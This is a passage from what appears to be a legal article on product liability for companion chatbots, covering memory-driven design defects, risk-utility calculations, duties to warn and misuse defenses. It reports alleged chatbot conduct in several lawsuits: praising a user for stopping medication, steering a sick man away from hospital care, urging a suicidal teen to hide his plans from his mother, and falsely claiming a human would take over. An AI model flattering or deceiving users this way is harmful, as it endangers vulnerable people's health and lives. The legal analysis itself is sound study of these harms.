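Dana's state is harder to classify. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, observes that when AI agents cause harm, the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. That describes Dana's state well, since no employee wrote her notes and she did not decide which of her remarks to keep. Selbst cites Curtis Karnow's argument that it makes no sense to classify a flaw in a self-learning vehicle as either a design defect or a manufacturing defect, because the vehicle is incomplete when it leaves the assembly line.

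Jurors cannot fall back on the usual comparison with identical units either, because no other user has Dana's notes.

The company might also argue that Dana altered the chatbot by confiding in it, since section 402A covers only products that reach the user without substantial change. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) argues that product liability can deal with products that learn from their users and change after sale. It relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, a Supreme Court case about a turbine sold as bare metal and later fitted with another company's asbestos parts. The Court held that the turbine's maker could be responsible for failing to warn workers about those parts. Dana's confidences resemble the asbestos parts because the chatbot company expected users to confide in its product, just as the turbine's maker expected someone to add the parts.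 The analogy supports a design claim less directly than a warning claim, because the case concerned warnings.

The greater problem with judging the state alone is hindsight. The obvious alternative is to delete the note about doctors, which would have taken no effort and might have kept Dana out of the hospital. Selbst describes the same problem with self-driving cars. After a crash, testing one more scenario always looks like a small burden compared with a death, but nobody could have known beforehand which of countless scenarios to test. Holding the maker liable on that basis would amount to strict liability for every crash the car causes, which he thinks courts are unlikely to impose. Dana's notes are therefore more useful as evidence of how the adaptation rule works than as the design to be judged.

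### The adaptation rule

The adaptation rule is a design in the ordinary sense, because jurors can consider what would have happened to all users under a different rule.

The rule can also cover failures that arise across several models. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who shows one chatbot signs that she is suicidal, which that model stores in its memory. A week later, on the same site, she asks a different model for information that would help her harm herself, and it answers. He uses the example to criticize proposals to hold developers liable for their models' conduct as employers are for their employees', because the developer's liability would then depend on which model answered. He thinks the real issue is whether the developer should have monitored for such signs and stopped all its models from answering. A plaintiff could describe the failure to do so as a flaw in the rule for sharing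 warning signs between models.

Lawyers will argue about how to describe a rule. Dana's lawyer might say that the chatbot follows saved preferences even when they conflict with medical needs, while the company might say only that the chatbot remembers what people like. The proposed alternative design can resolve this, because the part of the design at issue is the part the alternative would change.

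In *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2019) breaks an algorithm's decisions into stages, such as acquiring information, analyzing it and selecting a response, to work out which algorithms product liability should cover. Lawyers could use the same stages to locate a flaw in a rule more precisely. The software may have failed to register that Dana had mentioned medication, registered the remark but classified it as good news, or classified it correctly but still produced praise because the company's instructions favored agreement. Each flaw calls for a different safer design.

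### The objection that nobody designed the model

A company can reply that much of a chatbot's behavior was never designed. Ramakrishnan accepts that hidden instructions count as design, so a plaintiff could complain that they put too much weight on pleasing the user. But he points out that training is an automated process of trial and error, in which a model's parameters are "discovered rather than designed". If the instructions were faultless but the model had a dangerous tendency that nobody had noticed, the complaint would really be that the company tested too little, and he thinks asking jurors about the cost of an alternative design would confuse them.

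Selbst argues that a design defect is conceptually harder to identify in a self-driving car than in a typical product. The car's purpose is to handle situations that nobody has anticipated, so there is no stable idea of what working properly would look like.

Jurors can avoid some of this difficulty by looking at behavior instead of parameters. Ramakrishnan himself argues that in cases about cars, courts examine the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and overall fatality rates. They do not need to decipher an algorithm, just as they do not need neuroscience to judge a careless driver. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, similarly propose judging an AI system by features outsiders can observe, including its safety architecture, and using them to trace responsibility back to people. An expert for Dana could run the chatbot with and without its saved notes and compare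 the replies. Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving models advice questions with and without a memory profile.

Another answer is that people make choices throughout development. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, lists data selection, training, testing and tuning among them, and Sharkey has argued that such choices can support a product liability claim. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, finds that developers exercise most of their discretion early, when they choose a learning algorithm, its settings and some of the data. But they often reuse others' choices, so a company that builds a companion on another firm's model may have chosen little about the model itself.

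This second answer also supports the opposing side. Choi objects to treating an AI system as a self-contained object because doing so hides the human work behind it, which he would examine directly. He favors strict liability for now, partly because society does not yet depend on AI. He expects courts to move later to a professional standard, like the one for doctors, in areas where experts disagree, and to ordinary negligence where they agree on a baseline. Ramakrishnan would also examine the human work but prefers negligence from the start.

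The objection is strong against a claim that the model's parameters are badly designed, but much weaker against a claim about how the system adapts. Engineers write the software that decides what a chatbot saves, when it retrieves a note and where the note goes. They also choose the reward signals for retraining, and OpenAI was able to identify the signal it had added to GPT-4o in April 2025. A plaintiff who challenges one of these decisions does not have to explain how the parameters came about.

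Some complaints concern people more than software. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a program flags suspicious use of a model and employees then review it. How much review is reasonable depends on how good the program is, so jurors who consider only the program's design leave out the employees' part. Adding a negligence claim may not solve this, because courts often refuse to let jurors decide negligence separately from design defect. He cites a 1998 California appeal about the Chevrolet Blazer, in which the court reasoned that General Motors could not have been negligent in designing the car if the design was not defective.

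Choi (2019), in *Crashworthy Code*, suggests a narrower question that suits opaque models better. Since perfect code is impossible, courts should ask whether the design limits the damage when the code fails, as they ask whether a car protects its passengers in a collision. Dana's lawyer could concede that some replies will always be bad and focus on whether the company had a fallback, such as a separate check on messages about medication or a limit on how long one mistaken note can influence the advice. An expert can assess these ordinary engineering decisions without knowing why the model produced a particular sentence.

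The company could easily have foreseen that some saved preference would one day conflict with someone's medical needs. It may still argue that nobody could have foreseen Dana's exact conversation, but that is true of almost any conversation after a few hundred messages. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a *Journal of Tort Law* article about AI agents and negligence, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the specific path to the injury was novel, complex or obscure.

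### Whose expectations count

The consumer-expectations test would spare Dana from having to propose a safer design. In California, though, *Soule* requires that everyday experience be enough to judge the design. It may be enough to judge a reply that congratulates someone for stopping psychiatric medication, but it is probably not enough to judge a complaint that the software gave too much weight to a saved note, since few users know how it weighs notes.

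Dana's own expectations are a poor test of whether the chatbot was defective. After five months of sympathy and agreement, she probably expected more of the same that night. If her expectations were the standard, the most sycophantic chatbot would be the least defective, because its users would have learned to expect flattery.

The test refers to an ordinary consumer, which partly avoids this problem. But the ordinary consumers of a companion chatbot are its other users, whose expectations have also adjusted to a product that agrees with them. Jurors could instead ask what an ordinary person would expect on the day of signing up, after seeing the advertising but before the first conversation, when the product has not yet influenced that person's idea of safety.

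That date has a drawback, because users can legitimately change what they want. Someone who sets a character to play a villain cannot complain that it behaves like one. Jurors could count what a user deliberately requests and ignore what the user has merely got used to. The Third Circuit made a similar distinction in *Anderson* when it suggested that it might have ruled differently if the user had searched for the videos.

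If a California court disagrees, Dana can still use the risk-utility test under *Barker*. In the few states that keep the classic consumer-expectations test, a company could argue more strongly that its users knew exactly what they were getting.

People who never used the product face another obstacle. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which Ramakrishnan discusses, the plaintiffs sued the maker of the fertilizer used in the Oklahoma City bombing. They lost their design claim because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. A chatbot maker could use the same argument against a relative attacked by a deluded user, since the relative is not the consumer whose expectations count.

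Geistfeld wants to restore consumer expectations as the foundation of strict liability. He reads section 402A as a kind of warranty that a product will not malfunction in ways that frustrate its consumers' expectations. A safety filter would then be defective only if it performed more dangerously than consumers expect, and adequately warned consumers do not expect it to catch everything. The manufacturer would not be liable for every failure of the filter, but could still be liable for a truly bad one.

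His solution works best when one warning can inform everyone about a risk they share. Dana's risk came from her own notes. A general statement that AI can make mistakes would not have informed her that the chatbot had adapted its medical replies to her dislike of doctors. If such a statement were enough to lower expectations, companies could avoid strict liability by printing it.

European law avoids some of these difficulties. The EU's 1985 product liability directive defined a product as defective if it lacked the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", and its 2024 replacement keeps that standard. Judges consider what the public can reasonably expect, not what one user has come to accept. The new directive also requires them to consider a product's ability to keep learning and the specific needs of the group of users it is intended for.

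### Averages and the people at risk

Most American design cases will depend on the risk-utility test. California's standard jury instruction lists five main considerations: how serious the harm could be, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would cost, and what disadvantages it would have. The instruction doesn't specify whether jurors should measure likelihood across all users or only among people like the plaintiff.

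Scholars who write about cars have favored judging safety by large averages. Geistfeld argued in an earlier article, *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), that makers of self-driving cars should escape liability for a crash if their vehicles are at least twice as safe as human drivers. This makes sense because, as an NYU Law profile of him notes, the entire fleet shares what each car learns. The cars therefore all drive in much the same way, and the fleet's record accurately describes each of them. But a chatbot keeps what it learns about Dana only in Dana's notes, so its average record may not describe any of its users well.

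Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would call an algorithm negligent if it causes injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for humans and AI systems engaged in the same conduct. This test works for accidents per mile, but it is much harder to decide which humans to compare a companion chatbot with, since friends, therapists and novelists all do part of its job. An average can also hide a rule that treats a few people terribly, as it did in the retraining experiment by Williams and colleagues.

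Judging the design only by its effects on the people it endangers would be a mistake. Jurors would ignore what everyone else gains from the feature, and almost no useful product could pass. They should count the gains and losses for all users, but compare the product with an alternative that can also treat users differently. A safer ladder design applies to every ladder, but a chatbot can be made safer by changing its behavior only for users who show signs of danger. How much other users lose then depends on how well the software recognizes the users at risk.

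In an invented example, Dana's chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are in crisis. With full adaptation, 10 of those 1,000 suffer serious harm each year. In the alternative design, the chatbot stops using its memory and drops its agreeable tone when it detects signs of crisis. This design detects 80 percent of the people in crisis and cuts their annual risk of serious harm from 10 to 4 per 1,000. It also wrongly restricts the chatbot for 2 percent of the other users, who each lose $50 worth of usefulness, and it costs $2 million to build. Each serious harm counts as a $5 million loss.

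*Harms prevented* = 1,000 × 0.80 × (10 − 4) / 1,000 = 4.8

*Value of preventing them* = 4.8 × $5 million = $24 million

*Cost* = (999,000 × 0.02 × $50) + $2 million ≈ $3 million

The benefit is eight times the cost, so a jury could readily find the original design defective. The result reverses if the software is bad at recognizing a crisis. The last column below assumes it detects only 10 percent of people in crisis and wrongly affects 20 percent of everyone else.

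| | Good detection | Poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis detected | 800 | 100 |
| Serious harms prevented | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Value of preventing them | $24 million | $3 million |
| Other users wrongly affected | 19,980 | 199,800 |
| Cost of those errors | $1 million | $10 million |
| Cost of building the design | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total cost | $3 million | $12 million |

The company's expert could truthfully say that the original chatbot seriously harms only 1 user in 100,000 each year, and Dana's expert could truthfully say that it harms 1 in 100 of those in crisis. Neither figure changes the totals in the table. Averages mislead when a court only compares the rate with a benchmark and doesn't consider how cheaply the company could have protected the people at risk.

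The expert might also point out that, even with good detection, about 96 percent of the 20,780 people the software would flag would not be in crisis. That would be alarming if the software responded by calling the police, but here it responds by making the chatbot less agreeable. With good detection, the alternative design remains worthwhile until each false alarm costs about $1,100.

If *d* is the share of people in crisis whom the software detects and *f* is the share of other users it wrongly affects, the alternative is worth adopting, in millions of dollars, when:

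30*d* > 50*f* + 2

At 80 percent detection, the company could wrongly affect up to 44 percent of other users before the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. At 10 percent detection, the alternative breaks even at a false alarm rate of only 2 percent. Engineers can usually detect more people by accepting more false alarms, so the alternative is a range of designs, and a plaintiff needs only one that passes.

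Companies will argue that this comparison leaves out the benefits of adaptation. Suppose that memory also prevents 20 serious harms a year among the other users, perhaps by easing loneliness. Adaptation would then prevent twice as many harms as the 10 in the example, and removing memory for everyone would be worse than keeping it. With good detection, the targeted alternative is still better, because it takes memory from only 2 percent of the other users. It would prevent 4.8 harms and allow about 0.4 that memory would have prevented. With poor detection, it would prevent 0.6 harms and allow 4.

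Who has to prove these numbers may decide the case. In California, *Barker* would put most of that burden on the company. Where a plaintiff must offer a reasonable alternative design, her expert would have to estimate the detection rate and false alarms for software the company may never have built.

### Using the company's own experiments

The company may already have built an alternative design. Software firms routinely run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users different versions of a product and compare the results. If one version had a safeguard and the company released the other, the test records can provide evidence of the alternative.

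Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), three lawyers at BakerHostetler, describe a hypothetical trial in *USA Trends and Developments*. An adaptive consumer app has filters, rate limits and prompts to seek help, but they are off by default because visible safeguards reduce engagement. A vulnerable user suffers serious harm. The plaintiffs show the jury internal emails, A/B test results and side-by-side comparisons of the released product with what was feasible. The company stresses unpredictability and the user's own choices, and the plaintiffs reply that it didn't have to design the app this way.

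An A/B test of a safer version is good evidence on several of the considerations in California's jury instruction. It shows that engineers could build the safer version and that it worked at scale with real users. It may also show how many complaints or canceled subscriptions the safeguard caused. If the test took place before the injury, the company cannot dismiss the results as something it learned only afterward.

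Such tests are much weaker evidence about serious harm because it is too rare for them to measure. In the worked example, the expected number of serious harms in a month-long test is 0.08 among the 100,000 people using the original version. Companies therefore measure substitutes, such as the share of replies that clinicians consider unsafe, and an expert must connect these substitutes to actual injuries. The tests can also favor the wrong design, as OpenAI's did before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

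Lawyers will argue about what a fall in engagement means. McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026) raises the issue of whether a "safer" algorithmic design is simply a less effective one. If a safer saw cuts badly, its buyers lose something they paid for. People who spend less time on a safer feed may have lost something they valued, or stopped doing something they already wanted to stop. The fall by itself measures the company's lost revenue, so a jury would need other evidence of what users lost, such as surveys or records of which version people choose when both are easy to select.

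Outside research can also help prove feasibility. A plaintiff could cite the experiment by Stray and colleagues as evidence that different rankings are practical and cheap, but not that any of them is safer.

A company might decide it is better off not testing safer versions. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating the harm they cause, and that strict liability makes not knowing more valuable. Sharkey expects lawsuits to bring out information, as she says they have with drugs, whose makers must keep watching for dangers after approval. The answer probably depends on who bears the burden of proof. In California, where a company may have to prove that its design is better, one that has never tested an alternative will have little evidence. Where the plaintiff must prove that a safer alternative existed, the lack of tests helps the company.

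To be feasible, an alternative design must be possible to build and must leave users with substantially the same product. A federal court thought a safer Volkswagen microbus would fail the second requirement. A companion chatbot with no memory for anyone might also fail it, but one that turns memory off for a few percent of its users probably would not. The law must also allow a court to require the alternative. A social media company may have tested a feed with default time limits and found that it worked well, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers has held that Section 230 bars claims about the lack of such limits.

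The alternative design must not create a danger as bad as the one it removes. A chatbot that suddenly forgets a lonely person's history and turns cool in the middle of a crisis could make things worse. The least certain number in the worked example is the assumed drop in risk from 10 to 4 per 1,000. If the risk fell only to 9, even good detection would prevent just 0.8 harms a year, a benefit of $4 million against a cost of $3 million. An expert for Dana would need evidence from people in distress that the cooler chatbot helps them. A company could gather that evidence by introducing the change gradually while clinicians review the conversations.

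## Warning a user whom the system already knows

If Dana's expert fails to prove that a less warm chatbot would have helped her, her lawyer can still argue that the company should have warned users about the danger. A warning costs little to write, so the company can rarely object to the expense. The dispute is usually about what users already knew and whether a warning would have made a difference.

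### What a warning claim requires

In California, the plaintiff must prove that the maker knew of a risk in the product, or could have known of it from the scientific knowledge of the time, and that ordinary users would not have recognized it. She must also prove that the maker did not adequately warn of the risk and that this failure was a substantial factor in her injury. An adequate warning is likely to reach the user and states what the harm is and how serious it is. "Use with care" would not be enough on a drain cleaner that can blind people.

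Nobody can observe what an injured person would have done if the label had been different. Many states therefore presume that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning, and the maker has to prove otherwise. This heeding presumption grew out of a comment to section 402A that let a seller who had given a warning assume people would obey it. Courts later used the same assumption to help plaintiffs whose sellers had given no warning. California has not clearly adopted the presumption, and federal judges applying its law have mostly refused to use it. The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases may therefore have to prove what each user would have done with an adequate warning.

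Under the comments to section 402A, a product was also not defective if it carried a good warning and was safe for anyone who followed it. The Restatement (Third) rejects that view. If the maker could reasonably have removed the danger by design, a warning that leaves much of it in place does not excuse the design, because people overlook warnings or lack the motivation to follow them. A bigger label on Osorio's saw would not have answered his complaint that it lacked a brake. Similarly, telling users that a system remembers them would not by itself justify a bad rule for using saved notes.

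### The grinder without its guard

Luis Liriano was seventeen, had recently immigrated to the United States and had worked in a grocery store's meat department for a week when a grinder caught his hand. Hobart had sold the grinder with a safety guard, but someone removed it while the store owned the machine. The machine had no warning against using it without the guard, although Hobart had begun putting such warnings on new grinders in 1962.

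In New York, a manufacturer is generally not liable for a design that somebody else has substantially altered. But the state's highest court held in Liriano's case against Hobart that the manufacturer may still have to warn about the dangers of a foreseeable alteration, since a warning costs much less than a tamper-proof machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, Judge Guido Calabresi (1999) then upheld the federal verdict against Hobart, which had argued that the danger was obvious. He reasoned that people may know a meat grinder can crush a hand without knowing that guards exist and that they could ask for one. A warning can tell people how to avoid a danger they already see, as a sign on a steep road can point drivers to a detour.

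He also made causation easier to prove. If leaving out a warning greatly raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, the defendant has to show that the omission did not cause it.

Dana can also use *Liriano* to answer the argument that she altered the chatbot by confiding in it, because confiding is easier to foresee than removing a guard. If the company also argues that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, she can reply that fewer people know that saved notes can bias an answer toward what they want to hear, or that they could ask again with memory switched off.

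Courts do not always accept this sort of argument. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a later plaintiff who had never seen a warning label on his grinder. The same federal court ruled against him because it thought he should have understood the danger, and because nothing suggested that a missing warning had caused his injury.

### Two suits against OpenAI

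Zane Shamblin, 23, died by suicide in 2025 after a conversation of about four hours with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in November 2025, and their suit is now one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarizes their two warning claims. Under strict liability, the parents allege that OpenAI failed to warn of a danger of psychological dependency that it knew about, or could have known about, when it released GPT-4o. Under negligence, they allege that OpenAI knew the chatbot's human-like manner hid its limits and encouraged people to use it in place of human support. They say adequate warnings would have made users more skeptical and led them to seek help from people.

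They also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human when no human was there. If that is true, it was worse than showing no message, because someone who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it.

Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), written for a suit that Florida pastor Scott Winters filed in July, gives a more detailed account of warnings that faded. The advocacy group also represents the Shamblins. According to the complaint, Winters started using GPT-4o in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, the reply included advice to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate blood test the following February, the chatbot interpreted the result and offered to help with a treatment plan. By March it was giving him doses of supplements. The complaint includes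 a graph on which the disclaimers become rarer as his use grows.

In June 2025, Winters became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to leave the pulpit. ChatGPT told him he had a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to rest in his recliner. When he wrote that people at church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, the chatbot called him "incredibly brave". On July 13 he asked about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was probably "not something dangerous". Hours later he was in intensive care with blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors attributed to his lack of movement.

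Winters claims that OpenAI should have warned users about dependency, dangerous medical advice and the limits of its safety features. The only warning he acknowledges on the product itself was a small notice that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that users should check important information. His account is slightly less one-sided than the graph suggests, because even in June 2025 the chatbot mentioned a neurologist once and a "skilled provider" once, each time before giving its own opinion. The graph also covers only one user, whose questions became more personal over the same months.

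According to the newsletter Scenarica, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not built ChatGPT to take the place of doctors, and pointed out that the terms of service warn users against treating it as their only source of medical advice. The newsletter goes too far in arguing that OpenAI conceded a duty to warn. A defendant may deny having a duty and also maintain that it fulfilled one, and a remark to the press is not a pleading.

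The terms are still a poor substitute for a warning. A jury could doubt that Winters ever saw them, and general advice not to rely on ChatGPT as a sole source is not a warning that it might persuade a sick person not to go to the hospital. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that his use was unexpected. Winters alleges that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, and the day after he sued, the company opened its ChatGPT Health feature to all adult users in the United States.

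The company's better argument is that Winters already had the information. His wife is a registered nurse, people at his church had urged him to go to the hospital, and ChatGPT had once advised him to see a professional.

### When the product contradicts the warning

A chatbot can display a warning and then contradict it, which a ladder with a printed label cannot do. Character A.I. displayed a notice with its chats saying that everything the characters said was made up, but according to Megan Garcia's complaint, the characters often insisted that they were human.

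California law already has a way to deal with this. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the state's supreme court held that a drug company's vigorous promotion of an antibiotic could cancel out an otherwise adequate warning. The doctor knew of the drug's dangers and prescribed it anyway. The company's sales representatives promoted the drug, whereas a chatbot promotes itself in every reassuring reply. Its reassurance is also more persuasive than an advertisement because it responds to the user's own doubts. When Winters worried that he was being fearful, the chatbot replied that fear can feel like wisdom.

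This reasoning suggests that jurors should assess the notice and the conversation together. A plaintiff should have to show a pattern, such as disclaimers that reliably disappear as conversations become more personal. Otherwise, a company could object that it would be liable for every bad reply through warning claims. The company's logs would show whether the pattern occurs with other users too.

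Warnings given at sign-up can also become outdated. Winters signed up in June 2024. By his account, OpenAI introduced the memory feature that September and expanded it in April 2025 to draw on past conversations automatically, so no notice at sign-up could have described either change. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who sued on the same day as the Shamblins, similarly says in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that he used ChatGPT as a tool for emails and work for nearly two years before it changed without warning. Hobart would have had to track down its old grinders to add a label, but a software company can show a new notice to every active user on the day it changes the product. How far its duty continues after release is a separate question.

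### Whether a dependent user would have listened

The more strongly plaintiffs in these cases argue that the chatbot had captured the user's trust, the harder it is to believe that the user would have heeded a warning. Winters alleges that ChatGPT led him to disregard his church and his wife, a nurse to whom he had been married for 29 years. OpenAI can reply that if he would not listen to her, he would not have listened to a pop-up warning either.

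In October 2024, Winters was asking the chatbot occasional questions and had little attachment to its answers. A clear warning then that it might come to agree with him, and that its medical disclaimers might fade, could have made him more careful before he depended on it. By June 2025, the same warning would probably have been useless. A court that applies the heeding presumption should apply it to the user as he was when the company should have warned him. Otherwise, a company would benefit from waiting until its users were too attached to listen.

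The Supreme Court of California offered a partial alternative in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy whose maker had warned doctors rather than patients. The court allowed a patient to prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. If later courts use a similar standard for chatbots, they will have to decide whether a user's dependence is part of his "position". Including it makes the test more realistic but helps the company. Leaving it out helps the plaintiff, but the court would then be judging how a warning would have affected someone unlike the actual user.

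Winters did not get the chatbot through a doctor, so OpenAI cannot say that it left the warning to a professional. But a warning could also reach people other than the user. Winters complains that his family and doctors did not know about the danger, and a spouse or parent who knows the signs of dependence may act when the user will not. For adult users, this is an argument for general publicity, not for messages to relatives about a particular user's conversations, which would seriously invade the user's privacy.

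### Should the company warn one person?

If a substantial number of people are allergic to an ingredient in a product, the maker must warn everybody, since it doesn't know which buyers are allergic. A chatbot company can often identify the users who are at risk. ChatGPT, for example, had noted that Winters was dealing with complex health problems and looked for medical explanations.

The closest precedent is *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002). Heidi Happel had told a Walmart pharmacy about her drug allergies, and it filled a prescription for a painkiller that was dangerous for someone with those allergies. The Supreme Court of Illinois held that the pharmacy had a duty to warn her or her doctor. Pharmacies do not usually have to warn customers about the side effects of prescribed drugs, but this one had her information and needed only to make a phone call. Because this was a negligence case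 about a professional service, it does not settle what a product maker owes, but it does show a court requiring more of a business because of what it knew about one person.

The practical objection is weak for large companies. Winters alleges that OpenAI's software already scores every message for risk in real time and blocks some requests automatically. The safety summaries OpenAI tested in 2026 could also prompt a warning. A small developer that rents its model from someone else may have neither tool, so it would be reasonable to expect less of it.

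Privacy is a more serious objection, but its force depends on what the company does with the data. If software already reads a saved note to make its reply friendlier, using that note to add a caution reveals nothing new to anyone. It would be different if the company kept a file of users it considered unstable, or asked employees to read their conversations. A duty to warn could also encourage companies to collect more data than they need, or to ignore data they already have. Limiting the duty to information the system already uses to adapt its replies would reduce both temptations.

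Numbers make it easier to judge false alarms and over-warning. In the example of Dana's chatbot, good detection software flags 800 of the 1,000 users in crisis, and 8 of those 800 would suffer serious harm within a year. Suppose the software costs $2 million, the company shows each flagged user a specific warning, and anyone who heeds it avoids the harm.

*Value of the warnings* = 8 × *h* × $5 million = *h* × $40 million

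Here *h* is the share of people in crisis who heed the warning. The warnings are worth sending if *h* is above about 5 percent, despite the many false alarms, because an unnecessary message takes only a few seconds to read. But the redesigned chatbot in the same example prevented 4.8 of those 8 harms. The warnings would match that only if 60 percent of people in crisis heeded them, which seems very unlikely. The arithmetic supports the Restatement's refusal to let a warning excuse the design.

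Individual warnings also go to fewer people. The software in this example shows a message to 20,780 people, while a general notice would go to all 1,000,000. Users learn to ignore messages that are always there, so the over-warning objection applies more strongly to the general notice.

Once users expect the chatbot to warn them of danger, they may take the lack of a warning as reassurance, a problem the numbers don't account for. Someone in Winters's position could be warned about mixing two medicines but not about his groin pain, and conclude that the pain was harmless. Some flagged users would also resent the message and switch to a product with weaker safeguards.

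A limited duty seems justified. A company that uses a person's information to adapt its replies should also use it to warn them of serious risks that it knows the adaptation creates. It should not have to search every conversation for signs of illness. Warning people whom a user may attack raises different issues. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI denies it had any duty to warn that could have prevented the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

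### The notices California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires specific notices for companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their "adaptive, human-like responses" and their ability to sustain a relationship. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has many other uses, so it may well be covered even though people often use it for work.

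California's companion chatbot law requires all operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. They must also tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and advises companies to consider giving the notice anyway. Operators must have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user, at least every three hours in a continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

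The crisis referral is the closest the law comes to an individual warning, because it depends on what the user has said. The events in both suits against OpenAI took place before the law applied, but we can estimate which notices the two men would have received if it had covered ChatGPT then.

| Notice | Shamblin, 23 | Winters, in his fifties |
|---|---|---|
| May not suit some minors | Yes | Yes |
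| The chatbot is not human | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Only if a reasonable person would be misled |
| Referral to a crisis service | Yes | No, because his danger was medical |
| Break reminder every three hours | No | No |

None of these notices mentions dependence, memory or the system's agreement with the user. An operator that gives all of them can still face a failure-to-warn claim, because the law does not replace existing duties. A person injured by a violation can also sue under the law for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

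An earlier, broader version of the rule, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required the reminder for all users at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that. New York chose the broader approach, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

No published trial seems to have tested whether such reminders reduce dependence or harm. The trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did not test them, and even its heaviest users would rarely have seen a three-hour reminder. Most people who see the reminder presumably already know that they are talking to software. Winters trusted ChatGPT because it seemed to understand him, and he does not claim to have thought it was a person. A message that it is artificial does not directly address his reason for trusting it.

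From July 2027, operators must start reporting how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. They need not report whether anyone used the referrals, so the figures will not show whether they helped. Companies could find out more by randomly varying the wording and timing of reminders and measuring whether people stop, return or seek help. Researchers could also compare adults in New York, who should get the reminders, with adults in California, where operators need not send them.

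## Assessing misuse when the system influenced the use

A company that cannot defend its design or its warnings can still blame the user. OpenAI did this in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best known of the ChatGPT cases, when it argued that any harm to sixteen-year-old Adam Raine resulted from his own misuse of the chatbot. Judges developed the four defenses of this kind in cases about products that did nothing until a person acted on them.

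### Defenses made for passive products

In California, unforeseeable misuse is a complete defense, but makers can rarely prove it. The state's standard jury instruction requires misuse "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and jurors should treat it as the sole cause of the harm.

California uses the same test when someone has modified the product after sale. New York's rule is more favorable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the manufacturer had sold a plastic-molding machine with a safety gate. An employer used the machine to make beads on a cord, which would not pass through the closed gate, so it cut a hole in the gate. A seventeen-year-old employee's hand went through the hole, and the machine crushed it. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer is not responsible when someone destroys a key safety feature, "however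 foreseeable that modification may have been".

Comparative fault reduces an award without defeating the claim. The Supreme Court of California extended it to strict liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). A driver had hit a highway divider, his door flew open and he was thrown from the car. He had allegedly been drinking and was not wearing a seat belt, and the court decided that jurors could reduce the award because of such conduct.

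The fourth defense is that a later act broke the link between the defect and the injury. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as such an act. Under *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 California appeals court decision, someone whose carelessness drove another person to suicide is liable if it left the victim unable to control the impulse, but not if the victim could still choose. Another person's crime can also break the link, unless the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

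In all these cases, jurors could consider what a person did and treat the product as fixed. The employer, for example, thought of cutting the gate without any influence from the machine. With a chatbot, however, the user's next message is partly a response to the last reply, so the user's conduct is partly evidence of how the product works.

### Two accounts of Adam Raine's death

The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, gives their account. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within a few months he was confiding in it about his anxiety, and in December he mentioned suicide. ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources, but it also answered his questions about methods. In March 2025 it advised him against opening up to his mother. When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, it urged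 him to keep the plans between the two of them. He died by suicide on April 11.

His parents say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week in April. ChatGPT's memory had also stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". The software never ended a conversation with him, they say, although OpenAI's products routinely refuse requests for copyrighted text.

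In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes OpenAI as blaming "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", to the extent that anyone could identify a cause.

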